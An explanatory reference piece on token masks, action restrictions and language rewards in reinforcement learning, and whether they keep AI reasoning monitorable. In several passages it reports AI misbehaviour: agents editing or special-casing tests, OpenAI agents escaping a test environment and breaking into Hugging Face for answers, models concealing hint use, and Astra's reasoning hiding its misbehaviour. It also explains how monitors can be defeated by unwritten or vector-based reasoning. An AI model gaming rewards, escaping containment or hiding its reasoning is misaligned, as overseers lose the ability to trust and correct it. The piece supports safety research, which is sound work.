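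A closed list of commands provides a stronger guarantee, because the agent can't use any other command. If no listed command can change a certain folder, no sequence of them can either. But a list that includes a general tool, such as one that runs any program, guarantees very little. Narrow commands can still cause harm in combination, and with 10 commands and 20 steps there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, too many to check one by one.

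To guarantee an outcome, the designer usually has to control the environment. In the storage example, a program could check whether anyone is using a file before deleting it. This would prevent the harm however the agent worded the command, as long as the records of who is using each file are correct. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, they also restored the original tests before scoring, so editing the tests could never raise the score. The agent could still write code that handled those tests as special cases.

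Such barriers fail if agents can exploit weaknesses in them. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents exploited a weakness to escape a test environment that was meant to limit what they could affect. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

A restriction during training also doesn't guarantee good behaviour once it is removed. Huang and Ontañón's strategy-game agent, for example, played much worse without its mask. A model trained under a mask that blocks harmful commands might never learn to avoid them, because it never tries them and is never penalized for them. A designer can keep the restriction permanently, or let the model try the commands in a simulation, where they do no damage and earn a low reward.

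Blocking successful cheats during training can still have a lasting benefit. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes evidence that models which learn to exploit rewards may go on to more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage. If the environment makes a cheat fail, the model gets no reward for trying it, so training does not reinforce the attempt. Masking unlikely tokens provides this benefit only for cheats that depend on unlikely text.

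## Does restricting tokens keep a model's reasoning readable?

A mask that removes stray tokens probably helps keep a model's reasoning in ordinary words of one language, although nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates its effect. The mask can't make those words reflect how the model reached its answer. Recent models can also solve fairly hard problems without writing any reasoning, and restricting tokens doesn't prevent this.

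### Why people read the reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. Both people and other models read this text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well such checks can show what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

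Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reasoning in human language gives overseers a rare chance to spot intent to misbehave. They also warn that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour, and that changes in how developers build models could make such monitoring unworkable. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors do better when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

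A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model's reasoning is readable. If a model multiplies 7 by 8 and ends with "56", it gets the same reward whether its reasoning is in English, Chinese or a mix of both. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same credit.

### Mixed languages after reinforcement learning

The best-known case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it from a base model using only reinforcement learning, with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

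The training did include a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. Such a penalty can slow a change in style but can't stop a gradual one, because the reference model changes with the policy.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted how often several models switch between Chinese and English when solving MATH-500 problems posed in each language. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both. The table shows the results for Chinese prompts.

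| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers with mixing | Switches per answer | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Assistant training | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assistant training | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
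| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for correct answers and for using one language | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

With English prompts, none of these models mixed languages in more than 0.6% of answers, so the switching is mostly from Chinese into English.

The comparison between stages is suggestive but not controlled, as Li, Xin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differ in more than one stage of training. In the DeepSeek rows, R1-Zero surprisingly switched languages in fewer answers than R1, even though R1-Zero has a reputation for mixing languages and DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for sticking to one. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most likely token when generating text. Although R1-Zero switched rarely, it wrote twice as large a share of its tokens in the other language as R1 did (last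 column), so a reader who knows only Chinese might have found R1 easier to follow.

Successive versions of one small model provide better evidence. Mixing increased steadily during its reinforcement learning. Within a group of responses to the same problem, the mixed ones tended to do better, so GRPO made them more likely.

A bilingual reader can follow most language mixing, so it is a mild form of unreadable reasoning. Many switches are single technical terms, such as "undefined", which takes one token in English and two in Chinese. Others are stock phrases such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer". Sometimes the model changes language completely when it gets stuck, and it often fails to solve the problem anyway. Mixing is also easy to count, which may be why researchers have measured it.

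### Rewarding a single language

For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to

words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

To test this reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model's language consistency fell steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. Li, Xin and colleagues cite DeepSeek's result as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning, but their own tests were all in mathematics, where DeepSeek found hardly any loss.

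GRPO can magnify small differences in the language reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A response with 5% of its words in the wrong language loses only 0.05 points. But if all four responses in a group are correct and only that one has foreign words, it gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. A wrong answer among three right ones would get the same −1.73. Once the model solves a problem reliably, it can raise its reward mainly by improving its language.

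The reward does much less to prevent language drift on harder problems. If only one response in four is correct and it is also the only one with foreign words, it scores 1.95 while the others score 1. Its advantage is then +1.73, so training reinforces the foreign words along with the solution. Language drift should therefore be hardest to prevent on the problems where the model still has the most to learn.

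### Forcing a single language

Unlike a reward, a mask can rule out the other language completely. Li, Xin and colleagues masked the tokens of one language while QwQ-32B-Preview wrote its answers. Forcing the model to answer Chinese MATH-500 problems only in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. In a statistical test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 0.2%.

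On a second set of problems, from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when the mask restricted it to Chinese than when it could choose its language. The researchers' explanation is that the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems but switches to English out of habit.

They then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether a particular switch would help, and masked tokens accordingly. Over five splits of the data, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the examination problems. The standard deviations were 1.01 and 2.12, so the gains may be smaller than they look. On the examination problems, two-thirds of the network's interventions favoured English, even though a Chinese-only mask also helped on those problems.

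The 5.6-point loss came from imposing a mask on a model that had already learned to mix languages, so it doesn't show how much performance a model would lose by training under the mask. A model that could never mix languages might learn to do the same reasoning in one, as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model apparently did in mathematics. Li, Xin and colleagues also point out that a hard constraint can lower performance by itself. Ramamurthy and colleagues had found a similar problem when models sampled differently in training and testing.

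A language mask also needs exceptions. Chinese text uses Latin letters in formulas, variable names and program code, and the answer to a question about an English poem may need English words. The language-consistency reward is less strict, since a few necessary foreign words lower it only slightly.

### Does a probability mask keep the language consistent?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that combining top-p sampling with Keep Sampling Mask keeps the model's language consistent, but gives no figures. This is the most direct statement from a large training run that restricting tokens keeps reasoning readable. However, the same training also rewarded language consistency on reasoning and agent tasks, so the mask may be only partly responsible.

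A top-p mask could plausibly help by removing most accidental language switches before training can reward them. Suppose all Chinese tokens together have a probability of 0.01% at each step of an English response. A response of 10,000 tokens then has a 63% chance of containing at least one. After one Chinese word, more Chinese becomes likelier, because the model continues the text it has already written. If the answer turns out to be right, training rewards the switch.

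DeepSeek's experience with temperature fits this explanation. In the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. In the running example, that change cuts the tail's total probability from 1% to about 0.002%. A lower temperature can thus have much of the effect of a mask, although it also makes the model less likely to choose "But".

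A probability mask does little to stop language mixing once a model has learned it. Li, Xin and colleagues always took the most likely token, which is equivalent to using the strictest top-k mask (k = 1). QwQ-32B-Preview still mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, because an English word was the most likely token at those points. The base model mixed languages in 14.8% of answers under the same rule, so a mask computed from the base model would not have excluded every switch either.

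The mask's effect therefore depends on when the foreign words appear. It can keep accidental foreign words from spreading through training, but it won't remove those the model already prefers. An updated mask will also allow more foreign words if other training makes them likely. Comparing four runs, with and without the mask and with and without the language reward, would show how much each contributes.

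A narrow mask could also make reasoning less informative. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "however" in R1-Zero's responses and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 training steps. A narrow, fixed mask based on the starting model might have excluded it at many of the points where R1-Zero later used it. In that case, the text would still have been fluent, but readers would have lost a clear sign that the model was reconsidering a step in its reasoning.

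### Small vocabularies and invented codes

Research on emergent communication offers some older evidence that a small vocabulary can make messages easier to interpret. In these experiments, agents have to invent a language to solve a task together. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur and colleagues (2017) had one agent ask questions about an object that only the other could see. Each object had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, giving 64 possible objects.

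When the answering agent had 64 symbols, it could use a different one for every object. The agents could succeed this way, but their code had no separate symbols for colour or shape and didn't carry over well to new objects. The agents developed codes that people could interpret, with symbols for particular attributes, when the researchers gave them few symbols and also stopped the answering agent from remembering earlier turns.

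Both changes mattered because they limited the codes the agent could use. With 12 symbols and two turns, the agent has 144 pairs of answers, more than enough for an arbitrary code covering all 64 objects. With four symbols, it has only 16 pairs, exactly enough to report two attributes with four values each. Without a memory, it also can't give a symbol one meaning in the first turn and another in the second.

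This result doesn't transfer well to language models. Even a top-4 mask leaves far too many possible responses for the model to run short of distinct messages. A language model also has access to everything it has written. Its reasoning starts out readable because, unlike the agents that invented their own languages, it learned from human text, and the practical problem is to keep training from making it less readable. In Kottur and colleagues' experiments, interpretable messages came from a severe limit on the total information an agent could send, and a mask on unlikely tokens imposes no comparable limit.

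### Readable words and actual reasons

A chain of thought can be fluent and still misstate how the model reached its answer. Suppose a prompt asks for 7 × 8 and mentions that a teacher thinks the answer is 54. The model might adopt 54 because of the hint, then write out a multiplication that seems to lead there. A monitor would see an arithmetic mistake, although the error came from the hint.

*TRACE* (2026) summarises several studies of this problem. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a model's written explanation can misstate what led to its answer. Lanham and colleagues found the same year that a model's answer can stay the same after researchers cut short or corrupt its reasoning, which suggests that the model wrote the reasoning partly to fit an answer it already favoured. Later work found that models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned a hint in only a minority of the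 cases where they exploited it.

None of these failures requires an unusual token. "The teacher suggested 54" and a neat but irrelevant calculation can both consist of likely words, so a mask would allow either. The language-consistency reward doesn't distinguish between them either, because it only counts words in the right language.

Rewarding reasoning for how it looks may even make it less informative. When training R1, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the reasoning as well. Rewarding harmlessness in the reasoning favors text that looks harmless, whatever the model goes on to do.

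Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a different reward, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the model's own output. It is based on mutual information, the average of

log p(output | prompt, reasoning) − log p(output | prompt)

If an output has a probability of 0.5 given the prompt alone and 0.9 given both the prompt and the reasoning, the reasoning supplies about 0.85 bits of information about the output. If the probability stays at 0.5, the reasoning supplies none. The method needs no labels or monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

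Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less monitorable, for example by compressing it. Restricting tokens improved monitorability in all three. In models without this problem, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

This reward addresses a problem that masks can't. But a private code could in principle be as informative about the output as plain English, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether people can read the text. The monitors' improved results suggest that the model didn't develop such a code here. In a much longer training run, a developer might still want to combine this reward with a language reward or a mask.

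### Reasoning that the model never writes

A monitor can't read reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. In the first example in this reference, a model writes "The answer is 56" without showing any working. Every token in that response is likely, so even a tight mask would allow the response. A mask takes effect after the model's layers have done their calculations and changes only which token the model may write next.

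The amount of work models can do without written reasoning has grown quickly. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that were estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models tested was problems estimated to take a student about 6 minutes.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as one of several properties that monitoring depends on and that are weakening. In the technical report behind it, Taylor and colleagues say that some of these properties have weakened faster than they expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out.

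A model that can work silently may not do so in ordinary use. But *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that researchers had already noticed a change in Astra. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did.

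Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning mattered more for a second measure, how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. If the first finding holds, a mask during reinforcement learning comes too late to prevent unwritten reasoning, because the model acquires most of that ability in pretraining.

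Restrictions might even encourage a model to write down less of its reasoning. If a mask or a language reward makes a useful step harder to write, the model might learn to calculate the result internally instead. Length penalties, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* also used for reasoning tasks, encourage writing less more directly. None of the mask experiments described here measured how well the trained models could solve problems without written reasoning.

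### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Ordinary models have to write out long chains of dependent steps as tokens, which a monitor can read. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result that appears only in the last layer can return to the first layer only as part of the text. The model can also reuse internal vectors from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what earlier layers produced.

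Some architectures loosen this limit. A looped transformer runs its data through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With 40 layers and four passes, it can do as much computation per token as a 160-layer model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) says that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, and argues that such designs can increase unwritten reasoning beyond what lower perplexity already brings.

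Other designs go further and feed a vector from one step into the next instead of a token, which is the opposite of restricting the action space. Choosing among four tokens can convey at most 2 bits of information, and choosing from a vocabulary of 128,000 can convey about 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits. A model would use only a fraction of that, but it could still pass on far more per step than a single token can, including several unfinished lines of reasoning at once.

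A token mask can't restrict these vectors, and a language-consistency reward can't be computed because there are no words to count. Researchers would have to interpret the vectors directly, which is much harder than reading a sentence.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. The institute warns that one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear if such architectures replaced reasoning in text. The experts disagreed about whether that will happen.
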